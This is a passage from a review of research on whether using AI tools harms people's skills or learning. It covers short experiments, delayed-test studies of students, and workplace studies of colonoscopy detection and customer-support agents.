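People who had the line for all 16 minutes scored about 10% higher than people who never had it. Another group lost the line after eight minutes, and their scores fell, but only to about the level of people who never had it. They seem to have learned the game about as well as everyone else, so the fall in their scores looks like dependence on the tool.

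With 48 people in each group, though, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.57 SD or more, so it could easily have missed one as small as the 0.20 SD in the second fraction experiment. Karny and colleagues also think the game may be unusual, because it depends on quick perceptual judgements that leave little to hand over to the AI. Someone who types "answer?" beside a fraction gets no practice, but a player who follows the line still has to watch the circles and click at the right moment, so she practises nearly everything except choosing the target.

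Other experiments have also found no harm, or even a benefit. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people worked with or without an AI to find the root cause of a problem, then answered questions about the task without AI help. Those who had used the AI did no worse, and less-educated participants did modestly better. The questions covered the case they had just worked on, so they tested what people had learned from it, not whether they could solve a new one.

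*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes two more experiments. In one, with 117 people, Fan and colleagues found that those who had ChatGPT's help wrote better essays, with no detectable difference in how much they learned. In the other, Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to an assistant raised their unaided scores by 0.27 SD. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) mentions a trial with about 1,000 high-school students that found the opposite. Students who had practised maths with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 17% lower on the exam.

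An immediate loss is common but not universal. It seems most likely when the AI supplies a finished answer that the user can submit without doing any of the work.

### Lost skill, missed practice or lower effort

None of these experiments shows deskilling in the strict sense. The programmers had never known Trio, so their lower scores show a failure to learn it. No group in the cost-of-help experiment got worse on average. The fraction experiments come closest, because the participants already knew how to do fractions, but 13 minutes is too short for adults to forget arithmetic.

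In the study by Liu and colleagues, people who had used the chatbot for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the three easy ones at the start, while the controls scored 1 point higher. But the easy problems each took one step, and two of the three final problems took more, so the drop doesn't show a loss of skill. The controls may have stayed level because practice made up for the extra difficulty.

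Missed practice plausibly explains part of the gap. The control participants had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by hand, and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. The first of the three final problems was also an exact repeat of a practice problem. Control participants had probably already worked through it, while AI users may only have copied the answer. Missed practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading experiment, because five questions can't improve an adult's reading much, although they might teach participants how such questions work.

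The remaining possible explanation is lower effort. A skipped fraction problem counted as wrong, so skipping can account for at most 9 of the 17 points in the first fraction experiment and 3 of the 6 in the second. The rest came from wrong answers, which people also give when they are hurrying or don't much care.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI changes people's expectations. If a chatbot solves each problem in seconds, a minute of arithmetic starts to feel slow, much as people who get used to a higher income find their old one small. Each request then makes the next unaided attempt feel like more effort, which makes another request more tempting. They also suggest that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they can do, and so give up too soon.

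Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't measure expectations or self-knowledge. People might also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the chatbot. The controls lost a sidebar too, but it only showed solutions they had already seen, so they had less reason to be annoyed. Interviews with programming students in *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) provide some support for a change in motivation. Nearly all of the students said AI affected their motivation, and several felt less sense of accomplishment when they had used it. However, AI remained available in their courses, so their reluctance to put in effort may have been a sensible response to having an easier option.

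Paying people for correct answers would help separate effort from knowledge, since it can make them try harder but can't give them a method they never learned. The Irvine researchers did pay a bonus, and people who had had cheap help were still slower, which suggests they had missed practice. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee, but a programmer wouldn't learn how Trio handles errors just by trying harder. In the fraction and reading experiments, participants gained nothing by answering correctly, so low effort could most easily explain those results.

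Cheating can also distort the results. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did. They then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other tools, and required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use. Secret use of AI could have made the gap between their groups look larger or smaller, depending on which group did it more.

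### From ten minutes to years

Liu and colleagues warn that months or years of daily AI use could have profound effects if their findings hold over such periods, but they say their experiments don't show whether they do. The effect must either fade between sessions or level off. If each short session permanently lowered a person's skill at fractions by 0.20 SD, 50 sessions over ten working weeks would lower it by 10 SD, leaving her worse at fractions than almost everyone else.

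How far the effect could grow depends on its cause. Missed practice adds up only if there is still something to learn. An adult who already knows fractions would miss little, but a junior programmer who hands every unfamiliar library to an AI could end up years behind a colleague who doesn't. Lower effort might disappear after a night's sleep, or it might become a habit. Forgetting through disuse is too slow to have shown up in any of these experiments.

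Short experiments could also exaggerate the problem. Outside the laboratory, people seldom lose their AI without warning, and most have more reason to care about their work than participants have to care about three fraction problems solved for a flat fee. The experiments could instead understate the problem, because many people with access to the AI hardly use it. In the cost-of-help experiment, 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did, so the group averages include people who worked without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers a much longer period, eleven quarters of use on a commercial maths platform after ChatGPT appeared, and concludes that AI reduced both study time and the knowledge students built. But it relies on differences between kinds of problem and levels of supervision, not on random assignment.

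A better test would bring the same people back for many sessions and begin each one with a few problems to solve without AI. If AI users did worse than the control group at the end of one session but had caught up by the start of the next, the likely cause would be tiredness or annoyance. If they started each session a little further behind, the effect would be accumulating.

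## Experiments that test people days, weeks or months later

A test taken minutes after people lose access to the AI can be misleading, so a few researchers have brought people back for testing a day, a week or, in one case, 45 days later. Some found that people who had worked with AI did worse than those who hadn't, and some found that they did better.

### A gain that lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that the immediate gain mentioned earlier was still there a week later. They randomly assigned 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) with or without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an essay of about 500 words, using a short introductory text and the web. The AI group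 could also use ChatGPT on demand in a browser tab. All the students then answered five multiple-choice questions unaided. About a week later, 204 of them came back without knowing they would be tested again. They answered ten new questions and wrote a second essay on the same topic, again without help.

The students without AI got 56.3% of the first questions right, and those with AI did 6.7 percentage points better. A week later both groups had forgotten some of the material, but the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. Scores on the second, longer test were less spread out, so both gaps equal 0.27 standard deviations (SD). Chance alone would produce gaps this large about one time in 30 or 40. Only about two-thirds of the AI group used ChatGPT, and the estimated benefit for those who did was about 0.4 SD.

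Cheating may have inflated the first result. About 5% of the control group broke the rules on the first test, and the rate in the AI group was 12.6 percentage points higher. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could explain at most about a third of the first gain.

The evidence from the essays is weaker. While students had ChatGPT, their essays were barely better than the control group's. A week later, writing alone, they scored higher for style and clarity (0.30 SD) and for relevance to the question (0.26 SD), but these were the only two of the five graded qualities that rose reliably. The overall rating rose by 0.20 SD, which chance would produce about one time in seven. The scores average ratings from human and AI graders, and the human ratings on their own showed a clear gain in style but not in relevance.

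Both groups studied for about the same amount of time. Students with AI spent less of that time drafting and more reading and searching, and they enjoyed the work more. This fits the idea that AI can free attention for something more useful, in this case the material. Students with the lowest grades or admissions-test scores gained almost nothing (about 0.05 SD), although each subgroup had only about 50 people.

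Students who had used AI thought it had added 3.8 points to their score on the second test, close to the measured 5.1. Students who hadn't had AI guessed that it would have added 25 points.

### Asking for explanations or for text

Contractor and Reyes used a language model to sort the students' conversations by whether ChatGPT worked with the student, for example by explaining a concept, or did the student's work, usually by drafting the essay. The table compares each kind of user with the whole control group, in standard deviations (SD).

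| How students used ChatGPT | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had it explain (43 students) | +0.44 | +0.29 | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| Had it write (29 students) | +0.33 | +0.19 | +0.54 | +0.02 |

Students who had ChatGPT write their essays handed in much better work that day, but the essays they wrote without it a week later were no better than other students'.

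The test scores don't separate the two kinds of use so clearly. The difference between 0.29 and 0.19 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, and some students did both, so they count in both rows. The students also chose how to use ChatGPT, and those who had it write spent less time on the task. The table does suggest that having ChatGPT write did no obvious harm here, since those students scored at least as well as the controls.

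### Thirteen other trials

Contractor and Reyes also pooled their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized trials, in which students practised with AI and then took a test without it. On average, practising with AI raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations.

The effects vary widely around the average. At the low end, students with an ordinary chatbot scored 0.19 SD below the controls in a Turkish mathematics trial, which a later section discusses. At the high end, undergraduates who reviewed construction engineering with AI and a structured guide to prompting it gained 0.86 SD, while classmates with the same AI and no guide gained only 0.09 SD. Many of the larger gains came from AI that acted as a tutor or from teacher-led lessons, so they provide little evidence about what happens when people simply have access to a chatbot.

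The average is probably slightly too favorable to AI. It includes four estimates from Contractor and Reyes's own experiment, one of which is based on essays that students wrote while they still had ChatGPT. It also leaves out professionals, such as the programmers whose quiz scores fell in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

Only one of the 13 trials retested students after a gap. In that trial, 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned Python over ten sessions, some using an AI code generator and the others not. The two groups did about equally well on a test straight afterwards. A week later the AI group was 0.41 SD better at modifying code, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

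### Two experiments in which AI users remembered less

A Brazilian experiment missing from that pool found substantial harm after a much longer delay. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025), 120 business students had two weeks to research a topic in AI and prepare a ten-minute presentation. Half could use ChatGPT however they liked, while the rest were limited to course notes, library databases and ordinary web search. About 45 days later, 85 of the students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the others 68.5%, a gap of 0.68 SD. The plausible range is 0.24 to 1.12 SD, so the size of the harm is very uncertain. With every estimate weighted equally, including this one would lower the pooled average from 0.18 to about 0.15 SD.

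The ChatGPT users also reported studying less, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8 for the other students. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the score gap shrank from 1.1 points out of 10 to 0.65. The adjustment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of studying less, because having ChatGPT probably led students to study less.

Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the experiment can't show this. Nobody took a test just after studying, and the paper's forgetting curves assume that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT users may have learned less in the first place.

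There are other reasons for caution. More than a quarter of the students never took the test, and nobody checked whether the control group had avoided AI. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all the topics evenly, so it's unclear how much of it concerned material the student had studied closely. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The paper describes the ChatGPT group's scores as more spread out, yet reports a smaller standard deviation for them (1.5 against 1.7). The reported averages and spreads for study time imply a test statistic about twice as large as the one in the paper. These problems don't mean the main result is wrong, but it needs a replication.

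Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) tested people twice in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*. They gave 59 computer science students 30 minutes to complete three short C programs, and analysed the results of 55. Some had ChatGPT and the rest had Google with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs and the Google group scored 69%.

The students then answered ten questions about the work without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%, a gap of 0.71 SD. Both groups answered the same questions online 48 hours later and scored 39% and 52%, a gap of 0.77 SD. So the ChatGPT users remembered less from the start, but there was no sign that they forgot faster.

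The questions covered general programming concepts and details of the students' own solutions. For one question, students had to recall a line of code from their own program. Immediately after the session, 85% of the Google group could do so accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. This gap is unsurprising because ChatGPT had written much of its group's code. Students in that group credited themselves with 45% of their submitted work, compared with 81% in the Google group.

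As in the experiment with coding agents and tic-tac-toe, poor memory of one program doesn't necessarily mean poor programming skill. These students didn't have to write a new program without ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether they had become worse programmers than their classmates. It does suggest that a student can hand in good code and be unable to discuss it two days later, which is a problem for anyone who grades code as evidence of learning.

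### Learning from an AI's example

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in three experiments on cover letters, with more than 7,000 people in total. Everyone revised a badly written letter, then took a short lesson on five principles of good professional writing, such as using fewer words and making the text easy to skim. After some form of practice, they had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI. GPT-4o scored the letters on the five principles, and its scores agreed with human ratings about as well as two human raters agreed with each other.

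In the first experiment, one group practised with a tool that instantly rewrote a letter according to the principles. They typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, but then wrote better letters without the tool, by 0.38 SD. A day later, 87% of participants returned for another unaided test, and the tool users were 0.41 SD ahead.

People who practised alone were a weak comparison group, because a day later they wrote no better than people who had not practised at all. They had tried to apply the principles but got little feedback on whether they had succeeded, apart from one AI-written suggestion at the end.

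In the second experiment, everyone first revised a letter alone. The next day they improved it with the AI tool, with comments and a rewritten version from a professional editor, or with tips and examples from a Google search. In the unaided test that followed, the AI group beat the Google group by 0.46 SD and the editor group by 0.20 SD. The editors averaged 25 years of experience, but the AI's rewritten letters followed the five principles more closely than the editors' letters did. Lira and colleagues did not retest these participants later, so this result belongs with the immediate tests.

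In the third experiment, Lira and colleagues added a group that could look at a letter the AI had rewritten but could not edit it. These people later wrote as well as those who had practised with the tool. Compared with people who had practised alone, those who had seen the example scored 0.37 SD higher and the tool users 0.34 SD higher. A day later, the differences were 0.32 and 0.29 SD. Seeing the example also took over two minutes less than practising with the tool.

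Worked-example theory predicts this result. The result also complicates a simple case against AI-first design, because people who saw a finished answer without attempting the task learned more than people who attempted it without seeing an answer. But the benefit came from the example, so a letter by a good human writer would presumably have taught them much the same thing.

It is less clear how much better the letters were, because GPT-4o scored them on the same five principles that the tool applied. When human readers compared pairs of letters from the first experiment and chose which applicant they would rather interview, they picked the AI group's letters 54% of the time and those of people who had practised alone 50% of the time, a small but real difference. Lira and colleagues doubt that a single example would teach as much in maths or programming. Readers can see most of what makes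 a letter good just by reading it, whereas the answer to a maths problem may not show any of the method used to reach it.

### Essays and brain recordings

In the best-known experiment on this subject, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups of 18, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each group had three sessions. Electrodes on the scalp recorded participants' brain activity as they wrote (electroencephalography, or EEG). In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools, and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The experiment took four months.

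Kosmyna and colleagues measured "connectivity", or how closely signals at different electrodes are related. They report that it was strongest in people writing without tools, weaker in search-engine users and weakest in ChatGPT users. ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes later. In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands while writing without tools. The researchers call the long-term drawbacks of relying on AI "cognitive debt".

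Weaker connectivity doesn't show a loss of skill. Someone editing ChatGPT's paragraphs is doing a different task from someone composing her own, so her brain activity while editing doesn't measure how well she can write unaided. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, point out that lower connectivity could also come from shifts of attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation. To find out whether ChatGPT had weakened people's writing, the original researchers would have needed to compare essays that both groups wrote unaided.

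The fourth session came closest to doing this, because former ChatGPT users wrote alone. But those who had always written alone used ChatGPT that day, so there was no control group writing without it. Participants also wrote on essay prompts they had seen before, which could have changed both their brain activity and their writing.

Stanković and colleagues also raise statistical objections. They estimate that an experiment of this design would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Some comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group. The brain analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and the original paper doesn't make clear how it accounted for the false positives this many tests would produce. The paper is also inconsistent about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

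Their most interesting objection is that the search-engine users quoted their essays as accurately as people with no tools. If any outside help created cognitive debt, the search-engine users should have done worse. A simpler explanation is that they had written their own sentences, while the ChatGPT users often hadn't.

Kosmyna's team has been more cautious than some of the coverage. On the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) call the findings preliminary and list the small, local group of participants among the limitations. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reports scientists' warnings against reading too much into such a small experiment.

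### Why the results differ

The table lists the experiments that included a delayed test. A plus sign means the AI group did better than people who worked without AI.

| Experiment | Gap on the day | Gap after a delay | Delay | What the delayed test asked for | Time the AI group spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a science topic | +0.27 SD | +0.27 SD | 1 week | New questions on the topic | About the same |
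| First cover-letter experiment | +0.38 SD | +0.41 SD | 1 day | Improving a new letter | 11% less |
| Third cover-letter experiment | +0.34 SD | +0.29 SD | 1 day | Improving a new letter | Slightly less |
| Programming in C | −0.71 SD | −0.77 SD | 2 days | Recalling the tasks and the code | 32% less |
| Preparing a presentation | Not tested | −0.68 SD | 45 days | Questions on a set of AI topics | 45% less |

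The delay itself seems to make little difference. In the four experiments in the table that tested people twice, the gap was about the same after the delay as in the immediate test. None shows the later decline that the theory of desirable difficulties predicts. But most of the delays were only a day or two, and the one long experiment had no immediate test.

Time spent is a more promising explanation. AI users did worse in the two experiments where they spent much less time on the work. At Middlebury, where students with and without AI used nearly all of their 35 minutes, AI helped. A fixed period tests whether half an hour with AI teaches more than half an hour without it, whereas letting people stop when they finish shows what happens if they spend the saved time on something else. Contractor and Reyes warn that the Middlebury result may not carry over to ordinary coursework, because many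 students use AI to finish sooner.

Students also had different reasons to learn. The Middlebury students knew that a test would follow the study period, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a prize draw. The Brazilian students only had to give an ungraded presentation to a small group of classmates. Students who expect a test have more reason to ask ChatGPT for explanations than students who only need slides and can ask for those directly.

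The type of test also matters. The programming students and the essay writers whom Kosmyna and colleagues asked for quotations had to remember work that ChatGPT had partly done for them. Such tests favour people who did the writing themselves. The cover-letter experiments tested the skill itself by having people write a new letter, and the AI group did better. The Brazilian experiment doesn't fit this pattern, because students had to apply concepts to new situations and the ChatGPT users still did worse.

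The results also depend on what the control group does. In the first cover-letter experiment, the people without AI practised with almost no guidance, so a good example gave the AI group a large advantage. The advantage was smaller when the comparison was with people who had help from a professional editor. In the programming experiment, the control group wrote code and looked things up, which is a good way to learn.

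These experiments also involved little exposure to AI, however long the delay before the test. Participants used it for between a few minutes and two weeks, usually to learn something new, so a low score is better evidence that they failed to learn than that they lost a skill. Some of the trials that Contractor and Reyes pooled lasted longer. Students at a Chinese high school who had AI feedback on their physics homework for five weeks scored 0.03 to 0.21 SD higher in the end-of-term exam, though none of those gains was statistically reliable. In Sierra Leone, classes that used a guided AI tutor in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks gained 0.26 SD.

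Results may be worse when AI use is less controlled. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Strömberg and colleagues on Chinese secondary schools, where AI raised homework scores and lowered exam scores. The drop in exam scores was concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got unusually high marks for it, presumably because the AI had done it for them.

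## Evidence from workplaces: colonoscopy, customer support and software

Workplace records cover people who already had a skill and used AI on the job for months or years, so they can reveal deskilling that short experiments can't. But employers rarely assign AI at random, and workplaces also change for other reasons. In the best-known result, experienced doctors in Poland found fewer precancerous growths during colonoscopies without AI after their clinics introduced it than they had before. Researchers in Norway and Japan found no such decline, and customer-support agents got faster at working without their AI.

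### The drop in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have a higher ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Clinics can calculate the rate separately for procedures done without AI, which makes it a convenient measure of unassisted performance.

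Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that had joined a trial of polyp-marking software (CADe). The centres introduced the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. It switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in roughly the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

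| | Before AI arrived | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| ADR | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors' adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell by 6 percentage points. The plausible range is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and chance alone would produce a change at least this large about one time in 110.

Forgetting through disuse is a poor explanation for the drop, because the doctors had each done only about 39 procedures with AI (734 in total) and still did nearly half of their procedures without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when CADe was on. That is consistent with a less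 thorough search, but those viewers still had the AI, while the Polish drop occurred when the doctors were working without it.

### What else changed that winter

The Polish study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, and another important change besides the AI's arrival took place between the autumn and the winter. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres gave the freed appointments to people waiting for diagnostic colonoscopies, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

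In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that a heavier workload might have left doctors tired or short of time. However, the study counted only diagnostic procedures. If the same doctors had been doing screening colonoscopies in the autumn, their total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic procedures did.

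A more serious possibility is that the mix of patients changed. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, calls this a major concern in the critique *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the ADR, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age group and sex barely changed the result. But the researchers didn't know why 35% of patients in the first period and 40% in the second had come for a colonoscopy, and Zhou expects other differences remain.

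The waiting list could easily explain part of the drop, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. If the doctors were as good as ever, the usual 795 patients kept coming, and the other 587 came from the waiting list, then by a rough calculation the average would fall to 22.4% only if doctors found adenomas in about 14% of the extra patients, half the usual rate. That is about the rate among all patients under 60 in the study, yet the median age fell by only three years.

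The procedures with AI are another reason to suspect that the later patients had fewer adenomas. With AI marking the screen, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without AI in the autumn. If the doctors had just come to rely on the marks, they should have done at least as well with them as they had before. An earlier trial found that the same software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken their rate to about 34%. Patients with fewer adenomas would have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

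A hasty examination would also lower detection with AI, because the software can mark only what the camera shows. Doctors inspect the bowel mainly while pulling the instrument out, so the time this takes, called "withdrawal time", could have shown whether they were hurrying. The study had no data on it, which Budzyń and colleagues list as a limitation, as does Zhou. Detection with AI may also have been no worse than in the autumn, since the gap between 28.4% and 25.3% is small enough to be due to chance.

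Another objection is that two of the study's secondary outcomes, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the number of advanced adenomas, didn't decline significantly. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find this hard to reconcile with skill loss. The objection is weak for the first outcome. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of a fifth, the same as for the ADR. This drop missed the usual threshold for statistical significance because the number of adenomas varies a lot from patient to patient.

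The second outcome is more reassuring, since doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas (the ones most likely to become cancer) per colonoscopy in both periods. But advanced adenomas tend to be large and easy to see, so a modest loss of skill might show up first in smaller growths. The doctors also found only about 90 advanced adenomas across both periods, too few to rule out a fall of nearly half in the detection rate.

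The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the procedures but accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, by 12.1 and 8.4 points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That might explain why those two centres fell furthest, but it less convincingly explains why rates fell at all four.

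If exposure to AI lowers doctors' unassisted detection, the trials that favored CADe may have overstated its benefit. Many trials compare procedures with and without the software, and if the same doctors do both, using AI may have lowered their detection rate without it. In the Polish data, AI seems to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% when compared with unassisted procedures from the same winter, but not when compared with those from the previous autumn. Zhou replies that nobody can tell how much this matters without checking whether the control-group doctors in each trial had used AI.

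Replying later to letters in the journal, the Polish researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also treats the drop as a signal that needs confirmation.

### No clear decline in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of CADe. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven, the novices, had done between 100 and 1,000. Together they performed 5,013 procedures between late 2021 and mid-2025. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

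Norway's national registry records whether the doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 mm or larger, instead of using the ADR. This avoids waiting for a laboratory result but depends on the doctor's judgement of size. The table shows this polyp detection rate, with odds ratios comparing each later phase with the first. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

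| | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal | Odds ratio, with CADe | Odds ratio, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 | 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 | 0.92 (0.76 to 1.12) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The experienced doctors' detection rate hardly changed at any point. The confidence interval for their rate after the AI was removed runs from about 23% to 31%, so it doesn't rule out a fall of 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The odds ratio was 0.69 in Poland and 0.93 in this study. Even if AI had the same effect in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 14. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to.

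CADe also didn't help the experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been less enthusiastic about the software, and some endoscopists found its sound signal especially disturbing. If the experienced doctors mostly ignored the marks, they had no reason to search less carefully, and losing the marks would not have hurt their performance.

The novices found more polyps with CADe, and their overall detection rate afterwards was still up by about half of that gain, largely because of who did the procedures. In the last phase, three of the seven novices, who had found fewer polyps than the others from the start, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies. The other four did 420 of the 476, and their combined rate barely changed, from 37.5% before CADe to 38.8% after it. The odds ratio of 1.03 shows almost no change because it accounts for differences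 between doctors.

However, that odds ratio is not adjusted for differences between patients. The novices' patients were older in the last phase than in the first (median age 61 against 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15% against 26%). Both differences should have raised the detection rate, so they could be hiding a small decline.

A flat result could also mean that the novices failed to learn. Their last-phase procedures came an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, and they might have improved over that time without CADe. Or they may already have reached a plateau. Schult and colleagues found that trainees' detection rates stayed the same after their first 300 colonoscopies. There is no way to tell which explanation is right without a group of novices who never had the software.

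Randomized trials have not answered this question either. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) pools five trials with 3,158 patients and confirms that trainees and less-experienced endoscopists find more adenomas with computer-aided detection (CADe). It identifies how well they perform unaided after training as the priority for future research.

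### Three years of alternating in Yokohama

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese hospital that installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms. Between January 2021 and December 2023, its doctors did procedures in both kinds of room. The researchers matched patients from the two on recorded characteristics, which left 4,712 procedures by 53 endoscopists, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

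They then tracked detection with cumulative summation, a running total that rises when doctors find adenomas more often than expected and falls when they find them less often. If doctors were losing skill, the total would gradually turn downwards. In procedures without CADe, doctors who had started with an ADR of at least 25% kept improving, while those who had started lower showed no significant change.

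This result seems encouraging, but an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), overstates it by calling it the first robust evidence that long-term CADe use does not deskill endoscopists. Doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and all of these doctors worked at a hospital with CADe, so nobody knows how they would have done without it. The editorial does mention that the study covered a single centre and that developers of the software were on the research team. But it wrongly says that the drop in the conflicting Polish study was worst among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were experienced.

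The matching doesn't seem to have made the patients fully alike either. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients in the rooms without CADe and 0.7% of those in the rooms with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team argues that cancers this large (about 2 cm across on average) would be visible with or without CADe, so the gap probably reflects unrecorded differences between the patients. That is a reasonable defence of the software, but it also means that the two groups differed. The trend in unassisted detection could be misleading for the same reason if the patients in the rooms without CADe changed over the three years.

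### Does the drop appear only while people alternate?

Pedersen and colleagues suggest how the Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unassisted detection fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps people search less carefully while they alternate between working with and without AI, and recover once they stop using it entirely.

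If this is true, the Polish doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each polyp might partly wait for one to appear even when the software is off. That would be a lapse of attention, and it could fade within weeks of giving up the software. A skill that had decayed might also recover, but only through practice. The Norwegian data can't distinguish between these explanations, because the experienced doctors' procedures in the last phase came about four months after those in the middle phase on average, which left time for either kind of recovery.

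van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a related account, which they call "skill reallocation". With reliable software, a doctor might put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel. That could be a sensible exchange while the AI is on and a dangerous one when it is off. But the Polish figures show no sign of the benefit, since the doctors found no more adenomas with AI than they had in the autumn without it.

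The Japanese results count against the idea that alternating causes the problem. The Yokohama doctors worked both with and without CADe throughout the three years, as *Reply to Henry and East* confirms, and their unassisted detection didn't fall. The idea could still be right if detection dips in the first few months and then recovers, or if switching between whole days does more harm than switching between rooms. But nobody proposed either explanation before seeing the results, and neither has been tested.

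A change in the patients, perhaps combined with a small lapse of attention, would fit the results of all three studies at least as well. The difference in outcome measures might also matter, because the Polish ADR excludes sessile serrated lesions, growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas, while the Norwegian measure includes them. In the same correspondence, the Polish researchers agree that any loss of skill might be greater for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort.

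A better study would randomly assign doctors, not just patients, to work with or without AI for some months, then compare how all of them perform without it. It would need about 800 procedures in each group to reliably detect a fall in ADR from 28.4% to 22.4%, and about 3,400 to detect a fall half that size, even before allowing for differences between doctors. Data from the Polish trial may already allow a simpler test without a new study. If switching causes the problem, doctors should do worst on AI-free days that come straight after days with AI, and better after several AI-free days in a row.

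### Customer support during AI outages

AI can give customer-support agents whole sentences to send, rather than just a box on a screen as in colonoscopy. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents whose employer gradually gave them an AI that suggested replies during text chats with customers. This is AI-first design, although agents could edit or ignore the suggestions and on average used 38% of them. With the AI, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

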